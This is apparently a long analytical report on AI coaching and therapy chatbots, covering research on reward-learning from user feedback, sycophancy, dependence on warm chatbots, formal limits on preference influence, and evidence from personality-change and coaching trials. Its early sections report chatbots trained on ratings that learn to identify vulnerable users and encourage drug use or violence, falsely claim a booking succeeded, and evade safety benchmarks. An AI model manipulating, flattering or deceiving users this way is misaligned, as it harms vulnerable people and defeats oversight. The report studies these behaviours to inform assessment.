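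### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration that chatbots can learn such behaviour. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce well-rated replies more often and badly rated ones less often, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

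In the setting most like therapy, simulated users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that supported it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence, and sometimes giving instructions. This isn't very surprising, since every simulated user rewarded that behavior.

In the next, more worrying experiment, the researchers made only some users vulnerable, by describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and having them reward harmful encouragement. The other users were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Two users could make almost the same request and get opposite answers because their background notes described them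 differently. The effect persisted when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

A chatbot that behaves like this is hard to catch. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an assessor who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing none that involve a vulnerable user. Average satisfaction won't reveal the problem either, because everyone is satisfied. Williams and colleagues also ran public tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored no worse than the original model.

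Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. But in a separate setting, where the chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool, it learned to lie that the booking had succeeded when trained without this filter, and to talk users out of booking when trained with it.

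The researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, but this didn't help much, because the reasoning almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user.

The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers told the vulnerable ones to reward harm, so an assessor can't use it to estimate how many such users a real coach has. It does show that if such users exist and their ratings count in training, the system will learn to identify them. The researchers saw similar harmful behaviour emerge in other models, the largest about three times the size of the first. A therapy chatbot with a million users very probably has some who give five stars whenever it agrees with them.

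### What happened with real models and real users

In April 2025 a milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT, which millions of people used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update led the model to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

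The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' approval, which was in effect approval of the sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar reward, built from users' "Love" reactions to a chatbot's messages. It reports that, across ten past updates, the reward model's predictions of how often users would react this way correlated closely with how often they did (*r* = 0.95). The paper justifies the reward partly by its link with long-term retention, but warns that, used alone, it would mainly capture positive tone, and recommends separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. An operator can evidently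 predict "Love" reactions accurately without learning whether the messages are good for users.

Approval in ordinary use has the same weakness. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for any that might distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though they were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

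Most of these conversations risked harm rather than caused it. The researchers also found some users who had sent messages the AI drafted for them and immediately regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had come to believe conspiracy theories that the AI validated expressed no regret. Regret therefore can't be the only warning sign, because the most thoroughly misled users may never feel it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of human preferences trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, so training a coach against it would not reliably prevent the coach from disempowering users.

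#### How much is the ratings' fault?

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual explanation of sycophancy, that models learn it from training on people's preferences. They examined three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. One stage teaches the model from example conversations, and a later one teaches it which of two replies people prefer. On three tests of sycophancy, the models already had at least 92% of their later score before the preference stage began. That stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

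*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among those the reward scores highly. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' findings, because the condition may hold for some sets of preferences and not others, which would fit a rise in four of their nine comparisons. They also studied small models whose developers had chosen the preference data in advance, so their result offers little reassurance about an operator that keeps retraining its coach on its own users' ratings. Even if an operator collects no ratings, its coach may have learned to flatter from the example conversations.

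#### A month with a warmer chatbot

To learn what such training would do to people over time, researchers need to vary an AI's behaviour and follow its users for weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, with a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults. They altered a language model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and behaved as though they were getting to know the user. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned which version participants got, whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had just one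 conversation and answered questions a month later.

The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The first four rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two use standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, averaged over the month | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, indistinguishable from zero |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
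| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 |
| Social health after a month | +0.04, indistinguishable from zero |

The appeal of warmth also faded. In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Their sadness at the end of conversations grew. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person will develop this pattern. For people who also discuss personal matters, the estimate is one more for every 11.

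Kirk and colleagues correctly conclude that the short-term preferences companies typically train on overestimate how much people will like a warm AI in the long run. But collecting the ratings later wouldn't have solved the problem. The warm versions were still ahead by 4 points in the twentieth session, so a system trained only on that day's ratings would still have learned to be warm. The researchers had to measure people's health to see that warmth didn't improve it.

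The researchers set the AI's warmth in this trial, so the trial doesn't show a system learning to be warm. The model also wasn't trained as a therapist or coach, and a coach's warmth might keep someone working on a goal that does improve her life. The effects were modest, and 45% of participants came to both like and want the AI more. Still, attachment was greatest at a moderate level of warmth, not far above the researchers' estimate for a typical model released in 2025, so an operator could reach that level without building anything unusual.

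*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who already used social chatbots. Those who used them more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them at follow-up. It also reported that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. The study was observational, and lonely people may simply have used the chatbots more and stayed longer. Either way, an algorithm that learns from retention would count everyone who stayed as a success.

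#### The case for adapting anyway

Some researchers want AI to learn much more about individual users. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on everyone's average preferences produces a model that suits hardly anyone. If 60% of people like blunt replies and 40% like careful ones, a model trained on the average will lean towards bluntness and serve the minority worse. This matters in coaching, where one person needs a push and another needs patience. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation risks manipulating people and fixing their values in place, but thinks developers can manage these risks by letting the system adapt only within safety rules that apply to everybody.

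Such rules would stop a coach from recommending drugs to anyone. They would do less about a coach that learns which users will accept a smaller goal, or which will come back when it sounds hurt, because no single message has to break a rule. Williams and colleagues point out that a system that personalises its replies can look the same from outside as one that targets vulnerable users. Personalisation seems fairly safe when it changes only the form of the help, such as the length, tone and timing of messages. It needs much closer checking when the system can also learn to vary what it encourages people to want.

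### A model in which the user changes

Engineers usually describe a learning system's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible situations, the actions available, the probability that an action in one situation leads to another, and a reward for each step. The reward rule stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues add the user's state of mind, which they write as θ (theta) and which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action now affects two things at once:

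probability of (next situation, next θ), given (situation, θ, action)

The reward also depends on θ, so the same evening of overtime can score well under one θ and badly under another. If the system can change θ, it can change the standard by which the user judges it. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive to influence the user when every best way of pursuing it makes her preferences develop differently than they would have without the system.

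Anyone training a system in this model has to decide whose judgement counts at each step. Most developers decide this only implicitly, through their choice of method. The matches in the third column below are approximate.

| Objective | Which self judges | Similar existing practice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The user as she was at the start | Learning her preferences once, then optimising for them | The system holds her to views she would have outgrown |
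| Real-time reward | The user as she is at each moment | Recommender systems that learn from clicks | A brief unwelcome change pays off if it makes her easier to please afterwards |
| Final reward | The user as she is at the end | Training chatbots on people's judgements of finished replies | Any change counts as good if she ends up approving |

A system that favours the user's earlier self gains nothing from making her easier to please, but it can still harm her. A therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still believes in his unhealthy patterns of thought will go on encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them himself. Favouring the earlier self doesn't always prevent influence, either. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A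 system that favours his earlier self pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

Simple arithmetic shows how the real-time objective goes wrong. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him the first one loses the system 100 points. But seeing it makes him enjoy them, so each later one gains the system 100. The system breaks even after two steps and is 100 points ahead after three. It will therefore convert Bob if it plans three or more steps ahead, and leave him alone if it plans only one.

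Short-sighted systems aren't safe in general, though. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets a click now, even though it makes people distrust the recommendations later. A system that looks further ahead may avoid it. The bandit in the study by Hofer and colleagues looked only one step ahead, so it couldn't plan to change anyone over several weeks. It could still have settled on messages that felt good to read but had no other effect.

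#### No worse than doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids choosing between the selves. A system may act only if none of the user's possible selves would judge the result worse than the result of doing nothing. They call this unambiguous desirability. Among the policies that pass, the system should pick one for which no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the others.

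Suppose the employee's app can do nothing, coach her gently, or coach her intensively, and her earlier and later selves would score the results as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Earlier self | Later self | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gentle coaching | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Intensive coaching | −3 | +8 | +5 |

A system chooses intensive coaching if it adds up the two selves' scores or counts only the later self's. If it takes a weighted average, as in Pettigrew's account of changing selves, it still chooses intensive coaching unless the earlier self gets more than 60% of the weight. The rule excludes intensive coaching because the earlier self would rather have no app. It allows gentle coaching or no app, and since gentle coaching is better for both selves than no app, the system should coach her gently.

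Suppose instead that gentle coaching scores −0.1 for the earlier self rather than +1, perhaps because the reminders irritate her a little. Coaching then fails the rule, and only doing nothing passes. The later self misses a gain of 2 so that the earlier self can avoid a loss of 0.1. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may often forbid everything except inaction, and suggest that a developer who finds this should ask whether to build the system at all.

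The rule is even stricter than the table suggests, because it gives a veto to every version of the user that could exist, including versions that only the system could create. If a coach could turn the employee into someone who despises all self-improvement, that person's opinion would count against gentle coaching today.

It also leaves out the second-order desires that bring people to a coach. In this model, a self scores what happens to her but can't directly say that she wants to become someone with different preferences. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation. For example, the employee may find the reminders irritating but still want them.

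An assessor can therefore use the rule to find where consent is needed, rather than to reject every system that fails it. If gentle coaching leaves the earlier self worse off by 0.1, the operator can describe the irritation and ask whether she accepts it, and she probably will. If intensive coaching leaves her worse off by 3, the operator has to tell her that she would currently regard the result as worse than never having downloaded the app.

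### Five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the same model but think the inaction rule is too cautious. They argue that influence is unavoidable and often good, so developers should limit it rather than try to eliminate it. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. They propose that the system should improve the user's well-being, as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints.

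**Inner coherence.** The system must keep the total conflict between the layers below a set limit. Developers measure how much the layers' recommended actions differ at each step and add up the differences over the whole period. An app would do badly if it made the employee work late for her children's sake so often that she hardly saw them.

**Reflective endorsement** requires that when the user looks back at the end on everything that happened, her dissatisfaction is below another tolerance. She judges this by the preferences she has by then.

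**Bounded influence** requires that the user's preferences not move too far from where they would have been under a baseline, which is another treatment chosen for comparison.

**Epistemic integrity.** The system must not make a user's factual beliefs less accurate, on average, when those beliefs affect what she wants. An AI coach would not be allowed to tell her that all successful people answer messages at night, but it could correct her if she believed it.

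**Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open. If her answers conflict, it should avoid steering her into anything hard to reverse, such as resigning. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this.

The list is a good guide to what an operator should watch, but two of the constraints don't do what an assessor might expect.

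Reflective endorsement relies on the judgment of the user's final self, which the system may have shaped. Alice, who is content with her fast food, would pass, and so would the employee who now approves of answering messages at night. Kanwal and Tran note that the result depends on when the evaluation takes place, and mention asking over a longer period instead. That would detect approval that wears off, but not a lasting change that the user would have refused at the start, so the user's answer beforehand still has to count. The other constraints give some protection, especially if the system relied on false claims, but a coach can change someone's standards using only true statements and praise.

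To limit influence, developers calculate the gap each week between the preferences they expect the user to have with the system and those they would expect under the baseline. One limit applies to the sum of the weekly gaps, and the other to the gap in any single week. Kanwal and Tran present the second as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits only the size of the gap.

Suppose one coach moves a user's preferences away from the baseline by 0.05 a week for ten weeks. Another leaves its user's preferences unchanged for nine weeks and shifts them by 0.5 in the tenth. Both users end up equally far from the baseline.

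| | Gradual coach | Sudden coach |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in week 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Gap in week 9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Gap in week 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Largest gap in any week | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sum of the ten gaps | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| Largest change from one week to the next | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The weekly limit treats the two coaches alike. The limit on the sum penalises the gradual coach, whose total is more than five times as high, although the sudden one would alarm most people more. A user whose wishes shift slightly each week has time to notice and object, unlike one whose wishes shift all at once. The sum reflects how long the user has lived with altered preferences, but doesn't measure how fast they changed. To limit speed, developers should cap the change in the gap from one week to the next, shown in the last row. A cap of 0.1 would allow the gradual coach and stop the sudden one.

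Averages can also hide influence. The formula compares expected preferences, which an operator would probably have to estimate from many users. If a system shifted 2% of its users by 0.5 and left the rest alone, the average would move by only 0.01. If it pushed two groups of the same size equally far in opposite directions, the average would not move at all. The operator should calculate the gap separately for groups that might respond differently, such as people who are lonely or in distress, and look at the largest shifts as well as the average.

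The result also depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others, and they accept that leaving someone alone is a poor standard if the person is addicted. An operator could make almost any influence look small by picking a convenient baseline. For example, if it compares each new version of a coach with the previous one, every update may pass even though users change a great deal over two years.

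### What an assessor can ask for now

Nobody can yet measure a user's preferences well enough to apply these formulas with confidence, and Kanwal and Tran don't specify the tolerances. But an assessor can ask for four things that any operator should already have.

The first is the training objective, written out in full. It should state what earns a reward, who makes that judgement and when, and how far ahead the system plans. "We optimise for user satisfaction" leaves most of this out. If an operator says that its coach doesn't learn after release, the assessor should ask how it chooses between versions. A company that tries two versions on its customers and releases the one they rate higher, as OpenAI did in April 2025, is still optimising for customer ratings, but manually.

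An assessor who asks what the adaptive part learns from should also ask about remembered chats and all the training data, including the example conversations and any work by the company that supplied the underlying model. For each rating or measure of use, the operator should explain how a user could raise it while becoming worse off. The operator should also say what it does to counteract this, and whether it checked that this still worked after the last change to the rewards.

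Testing how a system treats vulnerable users matters most for a therapy chatbot, or for any coach that knows its users well. Reading random conversations is inefficient, so it is better to write matched pairs, in which a tester sends the coach the same request twice and changes only what it knows about the user. In one version she is confident and has close friends, and in the other she is lonely and says the coach is the only one who understands her. Fifty pairs on the subjects where users could most easily be harmed would be a reasonable start. The tone of the replies can differ, but the coach shouldn't encourage the lonely user to do something it advises the confident one against. Williams and colleagues warn that tests with unfamiliar material can miss what a model learned in training, so the operator should base some of the pairs on the kinds of conversation the model trained on. People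 should read the replies, because an automated judge may overlook subtler steering.

Finally, the operator should name its baseline and defend the choice. For the employee's app, a sensible baseline would be a fixed programme with the same exercises and reminders but no learning. If users rate the adaptive version higher than the fixed one but don't submit more of their reports on time, the operator should have to explain what purpose the learning has served.

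## Weighing the evidence from coaching and personality change

Comparing an adaptive coach with a fixed programme is informative only if the fixed programme works. The best evidence that one can work comes from PEACH, the largely scripted personality coach. Its trial results appeared in 2021, and researchers have analysed the data several times since. An assessor reading these studies, or any trial an operator produces, should ask whether people really changed, whether they had chosen the change, whether anyone else noticed it and whether it lasted.

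### The PEACH trial

In *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) tested three months of coaching, using small exercises, with 1,523 adults. Besides the weekly tasks and if-then plans, they designed short lessons about personality, prompts to reflect, exercises that draw on people's strengths, and feedback on progress. These should help people notice the gap between who they are and who they want to be, understand their own reactions better, and practise new behaviour until it becomes routine.

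Bownds (2021), in *Changing basic personality traits with a smartphone App?*, quotes the share of participants who chose each of the nine goals.

| Trait | Wanted more | Wanted less |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotionality | Not offered | 26.7% |
| Conscientiousness | 26.1% | 2.6% |
| Extraversion | 24.6% | 0.2% |
| Openness | 7.4% | 1.8% |
| Agreeableness | 4.1% | 6.4% |

The participants seem to have chosen their own goals. More of them wanted to become less agreeable than more agreeable, which an employer would be unlikely to choose for its staff. But everyone had volunteered because they wanted to change, and the researchers set out to recruit only healthy adults who weren't in psychotherapy. The results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to people whose manager signs them up.

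People who wanted more of a trait reported having more of it by the end of the coaching (*d* = 0.52), and people who wanted less reported having less (*d* = −0.58). Both changes are medium-sized by the usual standards of psychology, and both were still present three months later.

#### One month of randomised comparison

Everyone got the same coaching, but a randomly chosen control group started a month later. People being coached reported greater changes than those still waiting, which is good evidence that the coaching works better than doing nothing for a month.

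After that month, everyone in the trial had coaching, so the figures of 0.52 and −0.58 are best read as changes from before the coaching to after it, divided by the spread of people's scores. They can't be differences between coached and uncoached people over the whole three months. The same goes for the follow-up three months later.

Some of that change might have happened anyway. *The effects of a personality intervention on satisfaction in 10 domains* (2023), which uses the PEACH data, notes that people want to change a trait more when they are dissatisfied with related parts of their lives. Someone who signs up in a bad month will often feel better three months later without any help. If people on a three-month waiting list moved by 0.15 in the direction they wanted (a made-up figure), the coaching would account for 0.37 of the 0.52.

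#### Who was left at the end

Of the 1,523 participants who began, 552 (36%) completed the final questionnaire. Three months later 437 people answered, and a year after the coaching 157 did, about 10% of those who began. Those 157 were more conscientious (*d* = 0.27) and more agreeable (*d* = 0.35) than the people who had dropped out.

*Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024) describes the one-year results as initial evidence that the changes held or even continued, and acknowledges the attrition. The changes do seem to last among people who keep answering questionnaires. Nobody knows whether they last among the others, who may have given up, got what they wanted early, or disliked what was happening to them. If the 0.52 describes those who stayed, and the rest didn't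 change at all, the average change among everyone who started would be about 0.19. That estimate is probably too low, but an operator that quotes results only for people who finished its programme also leaves out what happened to those who dropped out.

### What friends and family saw

A user who has spent three months trying to become more conscientious may tick "I am organised" at the end because she has changed, because she wants the effort to have been worthwhile, or because she has learned to describe herself differently. So the PEACH researchers also collected ratings of participants from their friends, relatives and partners.

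Observers noticed a change in people who had wanted more of a trait (*d* = 0.35). For people who had wanted less of one, the observers' ratings fell, but not by enough to rule out chance (*d* = −0.22). In both groups, observers saw less change than the participants reported.

About 70% of the people who wanted less of a trait had picked negative emotionality, and worry is easier to hide than lateness. A man may feel much calmer without his sister noticing, but he may also have learned only to say that he is calm. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults* gives some support to the second explanation. It followed 165 people through eight weeks of social and emotional training. On questionnaires, they became more emotionally stable and more extraverted. An indirect measure, which infers how people see themselves without asking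 them outright, showed the change in extraversion but not the one in emotional stability.

Observer ratings also have weaknesses. Participants chose their observers, and most observers were very close to the person they rated. The PEACH plan's techniques include telling friends and family about the goal and enlisting them as a "change team". A partner who knows that someone is trying to be tidier will look for tidiness. Ratings from people who don't know about the coaching would be better evidence, and so would records of behaviour, such as the dates the employee handed in her reports.

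#### Which part of the trait changed

Conscientiousness covers several narrower traits, which psychologists call facets. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, examined the facets in the 552 people who completed the final questionnaire. They compared each group with participants who were working on a different trait. This is helpful because a general lift in mood or a wish to please the researchers should affect everyone. But participants chose their own groups, so the comparison wasn't randomised.

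People who wanted to become more conscientious reported moderate gains in productiveness and organisation, but not in responsibility. People who wanted to become more extraverted reported a strong gain in sociability, but none in the other facets. Observers' ratings showed only small changes that could have been due to chance. This evidence is weaker than the observer result in the main trial, probably because dividing people by trait left only 140 in the conscientiousness group.

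The employee would want to know this before she started. On this evidence, the programme might well help her organise her week, but she has less reason to expect it to make her more reliable. Her employer may also care most about productiveness and organisation, while her children would notice whether she had become more responsible.

It is also unclear which exercises caused the changes. Allemand and colleagues asked participants every week how far they had used their strengths, gained insight into themselves and practised new behaviour. When people scored higher than usual on these, they tended to be more extraverted or more emotionally stable the following week. The researchers found no such pattern for conscientiousness. The three scores also rose and fell together, so an operator can't use the study to decide whether to offer more practice or more reflection. Both this analysis and the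 one by Olaru and colleagues were exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't registered a plan for them in advance.

### An app with a human coach behind it

Unlike PEACH, a smaller trial kept its control group waiting for the whole programme. *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* (Jaworski, Balconi and colleagues, 2025) enrolled 38 people with multiple sclerosis and 22 healthy people aged 60 or over. The app showed each user's chosen values as icons in a circle, with goals, reminders and streaks attached to each. A user who valued spirituality, for instance, might plan five minutes of religious reading on weekday evenings.

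Although the participants chose these values and goals, the researchers chose which trait to target. They admitted people with multiple sclerosis only if their conscientiousness scores were low, because low scores are associated with unemployment and faster cognitive decline in that illness. Those are good reasons to offer help, but the participants may never have wanted to be more conscientious.

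After 12 weeks, 44 of the 60 participants remained. The coached group had gained more than the waiting group on one of two questionnaires that the researchers had given equal importance (*p* = 0.015), but the result on the other narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.053). Neuroticism, depression and anxiety did not change measurably. The researchers did not ask friends or relatives about the participants, or follow up later.

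Jaworski and colleagues report a *d* of 0.93 for the coached group, far higher than anything in PEACH, but they seem to have divided the average change by the spread of people's changes instead of the spread of their scores. The group's average rose from 40.2 to 44.5, and the standard deviation of scores at the start was 16.4, which gives a *d* of about 0.26. Allowing for the slight fall in the waiting group, and using the spread in both groups, raises it to about 0.4. Because an operator can make the same result look more than twice as large by choosing what to divide by, an assessor should ask for the raw averages.

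The trial also can't show what the app would do by itself, because each participant was due to spend more than six hours with a human coach, in person or remotely. The researchers want to find out whether AI could replace that coach, but this trial didn't test that.

### Chatbots against human coaches

Two studies compare AI with human coaches more directly, and their conclusions conflict. Both measured progress towards goals, not changes in personality.

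*Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) compares two trials. Both recruited undergraduates at a British business school, who named two challenging goals before being randomly assigned to coaching or a control group. In the first trial, which began in 2017, coached students had six monthly sessions with a professional coach. In the second, which began in 2019, they used Vici, a scripted chatbot that helped them define goals, plan actions and review progress. They could use it at any time, with a minimum of once a month.

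Students rated their progress on each goal and how hard the goal was. The researchers multiplied the two ratings for each goal, then averaged the results for both goals.

| Group | Students analysed | Start | After six months | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coaches | 94 | 27.7 | 41.3 | 41.2 |
| Control group for the human coaches | 85 | 26.0 | 33.5 | 37.7 |
| Vici | 75 | 26.1 | 39.4 | 41.1 |
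| Control group for Vici | 73 | 27.2 | 34.6 | 35.0 |

The result people usually quote is that the chatbot, Vici, and the human coaches did equally well by the end of the study. But the human coaching had stopped after six months, while students could keep using Vici. At six months, the students with human coaches led their control group by 7.8 points (*d* of about 0.53), and the students with Vici led theirs by 4.8 (about 0.30). Three months later, the lead was 3.4 points for human coaching and 6.1 for Vici. A chatbot that remains available may well be more useful than a human coach whose sessions have ended, but that doesn't make it an equally good coach.

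The scoring is also flawed, because a student who made no progress could raise her score by deciding that the goal was harder than she had thought.

#### The direct trial

In *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching*, De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026) compared the two kinds of coaching in a single trial of 114 leaders, nearly all from one multinational education company. In May 2024, 38 of them had four weekly one-hour video sessions with an experienced coach, 37 used a chatbot on WhatsApp, and 39 were put on a waiting list. The chatbot followed a script but used a language model to adapt the wording of its questions and summaries to the conversation.

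The table gives the effect sizes after a month, each compared with the waiting group. The last column leaves out people who made little or no use of the coaching.

| Outcome | Human coach | Chatbot | Chatbot, without non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with first goal | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Success with second goal | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Belief in one's own ability to cope | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
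| Stress (negative is better) | −0.52 | 0.01 | −0.06 |

All the results for human coaching were statistically significant. The chatbot's only significant result was for belief in one's own ability, and de Haan and colleagues discount it because the chatbot group had hardly changed since the start (*d* = 0.05). They conclude that only human coaching was effective.

Twelve of the 37 people offered the chatbot never took it up, compared with one of the 38 offered a human coach. The researchers still got a completed questionnaire from every participant, which is rare, and valuable because it let them include people who had abandoned the coaching. This was partly because the leaders were remote colleagues of de Haan and responded to his personal appeals. They may also have wanted his project to succeed, and they all knew which kind of coaching they had received.

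The researchers did not preregister the trial, so readers can't check whether they chose any of their analyses after seeing the data. The main results also rely on the leaders' own ratings. Line managers rated progress for the 81 leaders who allowed it, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the leaders' own (0.18 for the first goal and 0.29 for the second). Managers don't see everything, but with correlations this low, an assessor can infer little about what a manager has noticed from a leader's own report of success.

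### Why the studies conflict

The studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Vici's advantage over no coaching was about 0.30 at six months, and the later chatbot's was about 0.20 after one month. De Haan and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.70. If a chatbot's true effect were 0.30, a comparison of 37 people with 39 would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Their result for the first goal is reasonably compatible with true effects from roughly −0.25 to 0.65, a range that includes both no benefit and a benefit as large as the human coaches produced.

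The result was statistically significant for human coaches and not for the chatbot, but that alone doesn't show that the humans were better. On the first goal, the leaders rated their success at 65% on average with a human coach, 55% with the chatbot and 50% with neither. In groups this small, the ten-point gap between human and chatbot could easily be due to chance. The gap on the second goal was 13 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. The human coaches probably did better, but the evidence is much weaker than the headline suggests.

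Time may explain some of the difference. In the student trials, neither the human coaches nor Vici had put students ahead of the control groups after one month, and Vici's lead became significant only after six months. The leaders had only one month. Those assigned the chatbot spent an average of about 86 minutes with it, compared with up to four hours for those with a human coach. However, leaders who spent longer with the chatbot didn't report more success, so more time alone might not have helped.

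The student trials also dropped anyone who missed a survey. That removed 44% of the students assigned to Vici and 46% of their control group, but only 10% and 19% in the human-coaching trial. The Vici results therefore describe students who persisted for ten months. When de Haan and colleagues left out people who hadn't used the coaching, the chatbot's estimated effect on the first goal doubled, though it still wasn't significant. They say attrition made no real difference to their findings, which is right for human coaching. The lower estimate suits an employer buying a chatbot for all its staff, because it will also be paying for the third who never open it. Someone who is sure she'll use the chatbot can hope for an effect nearer the higher estimate.

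The leaders may also have been disappointed, since they knew colleagues were getting a human coach. Four people in the chatbot group asked for one instead. De Haan and colleagues doubt that disappointment explains the result, and point to an experiment in which people mistakenly believed their coach was an AI.

In that experiment, reported in *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* (Barger, 2025), each participant had one hour-long session with either a human coach or a talking avatar. Professional coaches were secretly speaking through the avatar. Afterwards participants rated the working alliance, meaning how far client and coach agree on goals and tasks and trust each other. The ratings were moderately high and didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the label "AI" doesn't seem to put people off. But nobody in that experiment got a text chatbot while a colleague got a person,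 so people given the chatbot in the leaders' trial could still have been disappointed.

Among the leaders, the working alliance averaged 67 points with human coaches and 40 with the chatbot. Together with Barger's result, this suggests that people will trust an AI coach that converses as well as a good human one, and that the chatbot of May 2024 didn't converse that well. Language models have improved a lot since then, so a coach built on a current one might do much better. Even so, an operator shouldn't treat a strong alliance as proof of benefit, because in the month-long British trial of warm and cold chatbots, warmth made people more attached without improving their health.

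Terblanche and de Haan worked on both studies, so rivalry between research groups doesn't explain the conflicting results. A chatbot probably helps people modestly with goals they chose themselves if they keep using it for several months. Human coaching seems to work faster, and more people take it up. Neither study measured character change, so comparing them doesn't show whether an AI coach can cause it.

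### Which features improve a goal

A coach can also help before any change begins, by turning a vague wish into a plan. Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested which features of a chatbot do this. They preregistered the experiment and randomly assigned 543 people to one of five chatbots:

- The simplest asked two fixed questions, like a form.
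- A scripted chatbot guided people through the process step by step.
- Another added suggestions from a language model, such as example goals fitted to what the person had said.
- Another gave the same guidance and added feedback from a language model, which pointed out missing details in the person's own answer and asked for them.
- The last combined guidance, suggestions and feedback.

Guidance alone improved people's goals and if-then plans, and feedback improved them further. Suggestions made no difference to the main measures. If the employee had written "be more organised", a chatbot that gave feedback would have asked her what she would do, when and where, while one that made suggestions would have offered her goals to choose from.

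This experiment gives no reason to think that leaving out suggestions would make users' goals worse. That is encouraging for anyone who worries about whether the goals are the users' own, because each suggestion gives the operator or payer a chance to steer the user. An operator that wants to offer suggestions should therefore have to explain what they are for. Some users may still need examples to get started, but a coach can wait until they ask.

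None of the chatbots made people more committed to their goals or more inclined to act on their plans. The experiment measured the quality of goals, not whether anyone achieved them, so it supports using a language model to help write a plan but doesn't show whether people follow that plan over the next three months. Schimpf and colleagues also cite an earlier study of goals for adopting new technology, in which chatbots built on language models did no better than rule-based ones.

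### Questions the trials didn't ask

Participants in most of these trials chose their own goals, but the trials may have influenced what they chose. PEACH users chose after seeing their personality profile, so an introvert who had never minded being introverted might have decided to change because of a low extraversion score. The researchers could have checked for this by also asking people for their goals before showing them the profile, then counting how many changed their answer.

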